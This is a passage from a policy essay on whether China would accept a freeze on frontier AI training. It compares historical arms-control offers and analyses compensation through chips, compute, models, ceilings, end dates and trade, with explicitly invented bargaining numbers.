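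Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud". After China's first nuclear explosion, the Chinese Government's *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) repeated that the treaty was an attempt to consolidate the three powers' monopoly and "tie the hands of all peace-loving countries". This fairly described the treaty's effect on China, because a country without a bomb needs tests more than one that has thousands of bombs.

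China's counter-proposal was similar to Gromyko's. On 31 July 1963 it called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and for a conference of the world's heads of government (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). China had no nuclear weapons yet, so abolition would have required less of it than of the nuclear powers. China could make the same kind of demand in reply to an AI freeze, for example that American companies delete their best existing models.

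In 1966 the People's Daily, the Chinese party newspaper, said the American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise, in connection with the test ban, not to use nuclear weapons first. The newspaper called this a fraud too, and China said it would not join the ban "under any circumstance", according to a press report, *Limited Test Ban*. The offer was weak because it was only a promise about intentions, and China had just acquired the means to defend itself. China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and never joined the ban.

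China called the first test ban a fraud in 1963, but in 1996 it signed a stricter one, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so the treaty would preserve a large American lead in test results to learn from.

In July 1996 the Chinese government explained why it could stop nuclear testing. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, it said that more than thirty years of effort had given it a streamlined and effective nuclear force for self-defence. It carried out its last test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. In the version of its statement circulated by the IAEA, the government said it wanted the test-ban treaty to have "universal adherence and unlimited duration". A permanent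 ban suited China, which had finished its main tests, because it would also stop other countries from starting.

China also had more say than in 1963, when three other governments wrote that year's treaty without it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that this time China took part in the negotiations from beginning to end and signed second, right after the host country. The rules were the same for everyone. Chinese negotiators had also insisted on a higher voting threshold for inspections, which need 30 votes on the treaty's 51-member council.

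The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has not ratified it either. China's compliance with the moratorium is also in dispute. During 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### China's refusal of three-way nuclear limits

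In the latest case, still unresolved, the United States wants China included in the agreement that follows New START, its expired treaty with Russia. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

Chinese officials refused to join nuclear arms talks throughout most of 2026, in nearly the same words each time. In February, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked China to take part, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand unfair, irrational and unworkable, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). In March the State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate that Beijing had refused even to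 talk, according to Report's *China refuses nuclear arms dialogue with US, says Thomas DiNanno* (2026). Mao refused again in October.

The gap between the arsenals explains much of this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, as quoted in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Beijing says the biggest arsenals must shrink first. At the UN in October, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called on the country with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He meant the United States, although on SIPRI's count Russia has more warheads.

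How fast China would catch up without a deal is disputed. Trump said in 2025 that it was "way behind" but would draw level within five years, as quoted in TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. To do so from 620 warheads, China would have to add almost 900 a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 in the year to January 2026. Still, China's arsenal had stayed at a couple of hundred warheads for decades, so it is clearly growing, even though Trump's date is uncertain.

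China's defence ministry gives a different account. In June its spokesman Chen Xi said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and never joins arms races, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). If so, a cap near today's level would constrain China little. Its refusal suggests either that it expects the minimum to rise or that it objects to something else, such as inspection. Inspection is riskier for a small force than for a large one, because an enemy that knew where 620 warheads were could hope to destroy most of them.

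On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limit on any of the three arsenals. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat China's demand for deep American and Russian cuts in his remarks. This is weak evidence of a change, since Li had repeated the demand five weeks earlier and Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* still described it as China's position after the meeting.

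That morning Trump had told Fox News that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up. Only Trump has reported this condition, so it may not be a real offer. A cut of that size is more than three times China's whole arsenal, but it would still leave the Americans with about 3,000 warheads, almost five for each Chinese one. Much of the cut might also come from warheads that are already retired. SIPRI's American total includes those awaiting dismantlement, perhaps 1,300 of them if the official stockpile figure of 3,748 from 2023 still roughly holds.

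Another option is a limit that China wouldn't reach anyway. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it might accept a voluntary promise to respect the old New START limit of 700. China would get equal terms and give up nothing. The MIRI ceiling on AI training is different because leading Chinese models have already passed it.

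The Shenzhen declaration is also evidence about whether China would police other states. China agreed to discuss how to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but accepted no limit on its own weapons. In his October speech, Li called for "strict constraint" on an unnamed state that has plutonium and three non-nuclear principles. This can only be Japan. Beijing seems quite willing to restrain a rival, as expected from the earlier example of the third state.

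### What separated acceptance from refusal

| Offer | Gap at the time | What it would freeze | What the weaker side was to get | Answer and main reasons | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Fewer than a dozen US bombs, no Soviet ones | All national work on atomic weapons, in stages | American know-how and disarmament at the end | No: the ban should come first, and the veto must stay | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
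| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan well behind in building capacity; final ratio 5:3 | Capital ships and many Pacific bases | Weaker American bases near Japan, lower spending | Yes: finances and relations with Washington | Japan left in 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Hundreds of tests by three powers, none by China | Tests above ground and under water | Nothing at first, then talk of a no-first-use pledge | No: it protected a monopoly | Chinese bomb in 1964 |
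| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Over 1,000 US tests, about 45 Chinese | All nuclear explosions | Equal rules and a say in writing them | Yes: an effective force already existed | Signed, but not in force |
| Three-way arms limits, to 2026 | 5,042 US and 5,420 Russian warheads, 620 Chinese | Size of arsenals | A place beside the two largest powers | No: the others should cut first | Dialogue without limits |

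Four of the cases fit the idea that a power that is behind will accept limits once its forces are good enough. China refused a test ban before it had a bomb and accepted one when it could retaliate. The Soviet Union had no bomb when it refused limits in 1946. Kato thought a fleet 60% the size of the American one was enough if the Americans had no strong bases nearby, though many of his officers disagreed. China's current refusal is the exception, because China says it already has what it needs. For AI, there may be no level that is good enough.

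In all five cases, the weaker side's response fits whether it expected to gain ground. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 were a few years from a bomb, and China is now adding warheads faster than any other country. Japan in 1922 expected to lose a race to build warships. China's position in 1996 is less clear, since more tests would have improved its warheads, but it could not have hoped to match the American testing record, and world opinion was turning against testing.

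If this pattern holds for AI, China's answer depends on whether its leaders expect to catch up. The chip figures put China in roughly Japan's position, with a richer rival outbuilding it. But most of the Chinese commentators who answered Amodei wrote as if China were about to catch up, as it was about to get the bomb in 1963. A government that believed them would probably refuse a freeze, even if outside estimates showed the gap growing.

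Compensation worked once, in Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty, which, unlike the Baruch Plan, delivered its benefit immediately. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union much more than Japan had received, but only at the final stage, and it failed. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 without any comparable compensation, so compensation is not always necessary.

Status has a weaker record as an inducement. China's place in the 1996 test-ban negotiations probably helped, and its exclusion from those in 1963 gave it a grievance. Yet Japan accepted an openly inferior rank in the Washington Naval Treaty, and China has so far refused limits that would recognise it as one of three great nuclear powers. Japan's rank may have mattered more later, when it gave the treaty's Japanese opponents an easy complaint. An equal vote on the MIRI council is therefore unlikely to persuade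 Beijing by itself, although it could make a deal easier to defend at home for decades.

Five cases can prove very little. A factor that was present or absent in each case by coin toss would match all five answers one time in 32. Someone who tried ten such factors would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match, and with twenty the chance would be 47%. Unlike a random factor, the expected trend has a good theoretical reason behind it, but it is also easy to judge whether a country "expected to catch up" once the answer is known.

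The cases aren't independent, since three of them involve the same government, and a different selection could have shown more refusals or more acceptances. All of them concern weapons, and in none of them was the weaker side asked to help impose the limit on its friends. The reasons governments gave may also be partly pretexts. Historians can compare Gromyko's speeches with what Molotov and Stalin wrote privately to each other, but Beijing has not opened comparable files on its decisions in 1996 or 2026.

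## Compensation in chips, computing power and models

The United States could compensate China for joining a freeze by handing over some of the chips, computing power or models that China lacks. In 1922 the United States compensated Japan by halting base-building near Japanese waters, which shifted the balance of power directly. Chips or models would do the same, so they would ease China's fear that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage better than money could. They would also be harder to give, because each concession would leave China stronger in the next dispute, as in Fearon's model of bargaining over objects that create power.

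| Payment | How fast it narrows the gap | Can Washington take it back? | What China would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips delivered to China | Within months | Only future deliveries and support | Factories that can make as many |
| Chipmaking machines | Over years | Not the machines, but spare parts and servicing | Experience with them, and enough fast memory |
| Computing time in data centres abroad | At once | Yes, within weeks or months | Chips it controls |
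| Use of leading models online | At once | Yes, the same day | The parameters, and so any way to inspect the model |
| The parameters of leading models | At once | No | Chips to run as many copies |
| Joint safety research | Hardly at all | No | Chips, factories and equal models |

### The H20 and H200 sales

Washington has already let Nvidia sell China some AI chips without asking for a freeze in return. Nvidia designed the first, the H20, to be weak enough to comply with American export controls. The US government blocked its sale anyway in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the chip or switch it off from abroad, and Nvidia denied that anyone could. Officials also discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

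The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. It matches the H100 in processing power, roughly, and has more memory. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Nvidia had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. China could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers had received. The Commerce Department said one aim of the rule was to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's, so the sales were meant to leave the gap largely in place.

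By July, only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the US Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

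By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That stock is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure, which would mean an implausibly low price of $4,000 per chip. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stock as sold, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

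On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. Trump had told Fox News that China might get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

### Arguments over relaxing the controls

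Kessler argued that the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips won't help Huawei build a rival system. Nvidia also wants the revenue, and Washington collects its 25%.

Opponents think the chips are worth more to China than the money is to the United States. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said America's best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The American think tank IST judged that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up part of their shortage of computing power for training frontier models, at least in the short term (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Anthropic cites an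 estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough safety testing.

A payment in chips would make the world safer while the freeze lasted but would make that danger worse if the freeze collapsed and the race resumed. It would shrink the American lead, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes disaster more likely.

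Chinese companies and the Chinese government also disagree about American chips. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the chips' effect "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chip industry. Prices support his view. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

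Beijing worries more about depending on a supplier that Washington controls. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Beijing seems to want foreign chips where its own are weakest and to reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei was expected to produce in 2026, so letting them in would have taken many of Huawei's customers.

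David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting the American strategy (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also said that China had largely refused delivery (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion. Some Chinese developers also seem to get better chips illegally. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting they were trained on banned Blackwell hardware.

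China's response to the H200 is weak evidence of how it would respond to chips offered as part of a freeze, because the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips and Washington could stop deliveries at any time. China was right to doubt the supply, which lasted less than a year after Trump's announcement. A single large delivery that China owned outright would remove that doubt, but it would hurt Huawei even more. It is also the kind of sale Moolenaar objects to most.

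### When a payment in chips could suit both governments

More chips would not give China a better model under the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, because 10,000 H200s running at half capacity would reach that limit in a little over a day. China could use any further chips to run more copies of existing models, and would also hold them in reserve in case the freeze collapsed. The same 10,000 chips could then match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in about eleven weeks, so the reserve would reassure Beijing and alarm Washington.

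Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, which is roughly today's ratio of seven to one. After resuming work, American companies would need 12 months to build a dangerously powerful new model, and Chinese companies, with a seventh of the chips, would need 84. Suppose also that each country would detect the other's cheating after 3 months and immediately restart its own work. China would accept getting such a model up to 36 months after the United States. The United States would insist on finishing at least 12 months before China, even if China cheated first.

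If the United States cheats, it finishes in month 12, so China must finish by month 48. China loses the first 3 months, which leaves it 45 months to build. If China cheats, the United States starts in month 3 and finishes in month 15, so China's building time must be at least 27 months. A deal therefore requires a Chinese building time between 27 and 45 months. China needs about 1.7 million more chips to cut its time from 84 months to 45. Washington can accept up to 4.2 million more chips before China's time falls below 27 months.

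| Lead Washington insists on | Time to notice cheating | Extra chips China needs | Most Washington would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1.7 million | 4.2 million | Yes |
| 12 months | 15 months | 3.1 million | 2.3 million | No |
| 24 months | 3 months | 1.7 million | 2.3 million | Yes, barely |
| 24 months | 9 months | 2.3 million | 1.7 million | No |

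In the table, a deal is possible if the lead Washington insists on, plus twice the time it takes to detect cheating, is no more than the lag China will accept. The detection time counts twice because slow detection makes China want more chips and makes Washington willing to give fewer. If Washington insisted on a lead of more than 36 months, no inspections could make a deal possible.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that building time depends only on chips. Still, the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped the United States could lock in would leave some room for a deal if inspection worked quickly. The chips in Hong Kong would cut China's building time only from 84 months to 65, still far too long to reassure Beijing in the example, and American politicians already object to selling that many.

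A single delivery would also lose its effect if the United States kept adding chips. With 1.7 million more chips, China would have about one for every 3.75 American ones. If about 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States, China would need around 4.4 million H100-equivalents a year to keep that ratio, which is five times Huawei's expected production. Either Washington would have to deliver chips every year, which brings back the commitment problem, or both countries would have to stop adding them.

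### Computing power that Washington could switch off

Washington would find it easier to lend computing power than to give chips away. Chinese companies could rent time in data centres outside China, with inspectors checking that they stayed within the freeze. Scher and colleagues would offer countries that join their treaty something like this, "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", although they don't discuss it as compensation for China. They want tamper-resistant controls built into the chips, partly because finer control would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

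Rented chips would give China's hospitals, schools and companies more AI, but they would not add to its reserve. China would need the chips most if the United States broke the freeze. The United States could then have them cut off within weeks or months, and in the example China would still need 84 months.

In November 2026 Washington gave Beijing good reason to worry about this. Its new rule requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if it later starts serving Chinese companies. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get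 a licence, according to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

The American government said it issued the rule because companies were using foreign data centres to get around limits on shipping chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Closing that loophole is a reasonable aim for an export control, but the rule means that a data centre in a neutral country would not be neutral if it used American chips.

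If the shared data centre were in China, American inspectors could watch the chips, but China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Washington would therefore have to count them as part of China's reserve, even though China had promised to use them only for permitted work.

The best compensation would be chips that China could use freely only if the United States broke the freeze. The two countries could, for example, lock a large stock in a warehouse in China and give the keys to inspectors from several other countries. China's reserve would grow if Washington cheated but not if Beijing did, so the limits in the table would no longer conflict. The plan would depend on locks that China couldn't remove and inspectors whom neither country could pressure. Beijing would also have to accept American chips with a built-in lock, and Chinese regulators have challenged Nvidia over suspicions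 that its H20 chip had one.

### Machines for making chips

For a freeze lasting decades, chipmaking machines might reassure China more than chips would, because once China could make its own advanced processors in large numbers, a later American government could not undo the compensation by stopping deliveries. The machines would take years to install and use well, so they would change relative power slowly. In the meantime, China would still need parts and servicing from foreign suppliers.

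Large Chinese chip factories would also make the freeze harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues rely on a concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and these factories would give Beijing its own source, which foreigners would have to watch much more closely. If that made cheating harder to notice, compensation meant to help China accept the freeze could make Washington less willing to agree to the deal.

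Politics in Washington is moving away from this kind of compensation. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks such restrictions would be a "pretty big red line" for Beijing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

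China would therefore value a promise not to add new controls, and Washington would give up less by making it than by lifting existing ones. But Trump may not be able to keep that promise. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. Members of both parties worry about China getting advanced chips.

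### Access to American models

The United States could also give China the parameters of its best model. This would close the gap in models immediately, and the gap could not reopen during a freeze unless someone cheated. In the index example, China's best model would go from 152 to 160 without any new training. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its much larger stock of chips, so it could still run many more copies.

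If Washington shared a model's parameters, it could not take them back. Chinese engineers could remove the model's safeguards, and the Chinese army could use it to look for weaknesses in American networks. Beijing might also wonder whether the model had hidden flaws. Washington seems to have made no public offer of this kind, and its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models suggest it is unlikely to make one.

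Access to models over the internet would be easier to withdraw, but Chinese laboratories could use it for distillation. Distillation might matter less under a freeze that limited further training. Chinese users would still have to send their questions to computers in another country, and a bank or ministry could hardly depend on a service that Washington might shut off during a crisis.

A narrower offer might suit both sides better. American companies could use a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to scan the software of Chinese power grids or hospitals and report the flaws to their owners. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, worries that American models can find flaws in Chinese infrastructure, but these models can also help to repair them. With access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. China would become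 harder to attack without getting the model itself. But its engineers would have to show their code to an American company, and they could not know whether the company had reported everything it found.

### Joint safety research

The United States would give up the least by offering safety research, because methods for testing and controlling models do little to change which country is ahead. Sharing them would also benefit Americans. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A safer DeepSeek model would protect Americans because anyone can download it.

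For the same reason, the research would not compensate China much. China would have safer models but no more chips, and it would still be second. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but believes they work best when the United States has a large lead, so it would not want to narrow that lead in exchange for China's cooperation. Guo thinks official talks have probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to in Washington.

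Joint research on inspection could be worth more than either side's safety methods. In the example, if Washington insists on a lead of 24 months, cutting the time it takes to detect cheating from nine months to three makes a deal possible. It also lowers the number of extra chips China needs from 2.3 million to 1.7 million. Engineers from both countries would have to build and test the monitoring equipment together, because neither government would trust a device that only the other side understood.

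## Compensation through rules, time limits and other bargains

The United States could also compensate China without sending it chips. It could accept stricter limits than China does, share control of the freeze, set an end date for it, or make concessions on tariffs or security. China would still be behind in AI when it signed, but the gap might not last as long or might matter less.

### Ceilings that bind the leader harder

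The MIRI draft sets the same training ceiling for every country, so in the earlier index example the best American model stays at 160 and the best Chinese one at 152. A higher ceiling for China would let Chinese companies keep training until one of their models also scored 160, while American companies would have to stop training new models immediately. The naval limits of 1922 did the opposite, giving the higher ceiling to the stronger powers.

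A Chinese laboratory that aimed for 160 might overshoot and take the lead. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body examine copies of a model during an approved training run and pause the run if the model looked worrying. As a partial remedy, inspectors could use the same power to stop a Chinese run at 160. China would then have no reason to fear having the second-best models, but it would still have far fewer chips to run them on. Washington would worry that Chinese engineers, unlike American ones, had recent practice in frontier training.

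An equal limit on chips could constrain the United States more than China. The draft lets the Executive Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so that nobody can stockpile them for a breakout. Suppose each country could instead install at most one million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 would fit under that limit. If American companies take about 72% of Nvidia's output, they would have to cut their purchases from more than 16 million to one million.

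If the United States and China started with the 14 million and 2 million chips in the earlier example, they would have 19 million and 6.4 million after five years, and the American advantage would shrink from sevenfold to threefold. It would shrink faster in practice, because AI chips typically last only a few years and the large American stock would wear out. This term would ease China's fear that the gap in running models keeps growing during a freeze, but it would also cost Nvidia most of its sales, so it may be the hardest of these terms to get through Congress.

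### What a veto can and cannot do

Its veto on the council would protect China from an American attempt to rewrite the rules, for example to exempt a military project. This would be a real concession for Washington. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

But a veto only stops changes, and the country that is behind is more likely to want them. If Chinese chip factories had caught up by 2035 and Beijing asked for a higher ceiling, Washington could veto it.

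The United States could also use the veto to block a surprise inspection of its own sites, reject the inspectors, and apparently block a finding that it had broken the rules. China could still rely on continuous monitoring of declared sites and its own intelligence services. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence act alone, with force as a last resort, but that right is worth more to the stronger country.

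Beijing might do better to trade part of its veto for the right to order a fixed number of inspections on American soil each year. It would then have to admit more American inspectors.

### An end date

The MIRI draft has no end date. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but any amendment would need both members' consent. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. If China left by the rules, it would therefore have fewer chips than when it joined. Scher and colleagues want to deter countries from leaving because one departure could restart the race.

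A freeze with an expiry date would end on a set day unless both countries renewed it. This addresses China's fear of being permanently second and, like the original 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets the weaker side withhold its agreement to an extension. A known end date would also let Chinese companies prepare in advance, so the race would resume with the American lead still at 8 points. In the earlier breakout example, the lead grew from 8 points to 15 because American companies could restart six months sooner.

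The remaining fear is what each side will do before the date arrives, and the current US-China trade truce shows how governments think about this. It began as a one-year deal in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the two governments later extended it by two months to 10 January 2027. Washington had at first considered three to six months and Beijing wanted longer, according to the Ukrainian report *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* from Finance.ua. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said that China could accept two months because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in that time.

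Both governments would apply Wu's reasoning to a freeze. An expiry date in 2029 would probably suit the United States, whose chip stock is growing faster, while one in 2040 might suit China if its factories improve as planned. A date chosen for either reason could also restart the race before anyone had learned to control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits only after years of proven success in research on how to control it.

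The two countries could instead tie the end of the freeze to the size of the gap. China could leave without penalty if inspectors found that the American chip stock had passed, say, eight times China's. The freeze could then last for decades without requiring China to stay in while its position got much worse.

### Sealing chips and matching restart times

Washington could also give up part of its lead. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1922 naval treaty required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, so there is precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.

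Chips are better to surrender than models, because inspectors can count chips and lock them away but can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a model file. In the earlier example of two chip stocks, China would accept finishing a dangerous model at most 36 months after the United States. If China noticed cheating after three months and received no chips, the United States would have to seal about 10.7 million of its 14 million chips. If it also gave China one million, it would need to seal only 6.7 million. Each chip given away would therefore reduce the number sealed by about four.

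Locks in an American warehouse would not reassure Beijing much, since the United States could break them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft:

- Moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.
- Installing kill switches with which each power could permanently shut down the other's clusters.
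- Building chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

Any of these would ease China's fear of a breakout, because China would no longer have to catch up after one. But a kill switch would also give Beijing a weapon in a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States has more chips to lose. Hackers might also find the switch. Scher and colleagues think secure controls inside chips are still two to five years away.

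A cheaper design would give both countries the same restart time. If American data centres had to remove some of the equipment that training needs, and replacing it took an extra six months, American companies in the breakout example would need nine months to resume training, as Chinese ones do. An American breakout that China noticed after three months would then give America a lead of 11.5 points instead of 18.5. But a Chinese breakout that went unnoticed for three months would cut the American lead to 4.5 points, whereas under the old restart times the lead would have grown.

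### Tariffs, minerals and security

Trade and AI are already part of the same negotiations. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments put the AI dialogue and the incident channel into an eight-point package with mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, Mint reported.

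Tariff cuts make China richer but do not narrow the AI gap. In the earlier example, a freeze that gave China 6 and the United States 10 was worth −2 to China when k, the weight Beijing puts on the gap, was 2. If only gains that Washington could turn into power count towards the gap, a tariff cut worth 1 raises the value to −1, and China still refuses. Transferring one unit of the American AI advantage to China instead would raise the value to 3.

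Trade concessions can still secure China's agreement, but they must grow as China's fear grows. At k = 3 the tariff concession would have to be worth more than 6, as much as the freeze itself, while shifting less than one unit of AI advantage would be enough. Money could close the gap if China could spend it on the best chips, but American export controls are meant to prevent that. Beijing may also be unwilling to trade away its place in the race at all, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as former American official Chris McGuire says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

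Security concessions differ because they can reduce what Washington could do with its lead. If limits on American missiles or missile defences near China cut k from 2 to 1, the freeze would be worth 2 to Beijing even though the gap was still 4. In the first stage of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, both countries would make a weaker concession by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. That promise addresses the worry of China's security minister, but nobody could verify that either country intended to keep it.

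Limits on missiles are easier to check but harder to deliver, because American allies in Asia would object. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects that the new Congress could complicate policy towards China, and Taiwan is one possible point of pressure.

China's minerals may be more useful to Beijing as a way to hold the United States to its promises than as something to sell. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, and its export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. If the United States stopped providing the compensation it had promised for China's help with a freeze, China could stop mineral shipments. This threat would weaken over a long freeze, because American officials are already urging other countries to find new suppliers.

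### A staged deal, step by step

A country that has just received a single large payment is tempted to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe a six-stage path, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with declarations and shared information, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The whole treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and the last two would be for making superintelligence safe and then building it. China gets no separate payment at any stage, and nearly all the real burdens begin in the fourth.

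The sequence below adds payments. The numbers are invented, and they assume that nobody can undo a completed step.

| Step | Change for China | Change for the US | China's total | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both declare their data centres and announce large training runs | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The US cuts tariffs | +2 | –1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. China admits inspectors, and both stop large training runs | –4 | +6 | –1 | 6 |
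| 4. The US seals some chips and sends others to China | +14 | –8 | 13 | –2 |
| 5. China brings its partners into the freeze | –15 | +20 | –2 | 18 |
| 6. The US delivers the remaining chips | +12 | –9 | 10 | 9 |

Both countries would be much better off after step 6 than with no deal. But China is most tempted to leave after step 4, when it has 13 and its heaviest burden is still ahead. The United States is most tempted after step 5, when it could keep 18 by cancelling the last delivery.

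These temptations undo the earlier steps as well. If China expects Washington to cancel step 6, it will stop at 13 instead of pressing its partners and ending at −2. Washington will expect that, so it will keep its 6 and never deliver the chips in step 4. China will then refuse inspectors, and Washington will see no point in cutting tariffs. Only step 1 survives, which is still a little more than the two governments have agreed so far.

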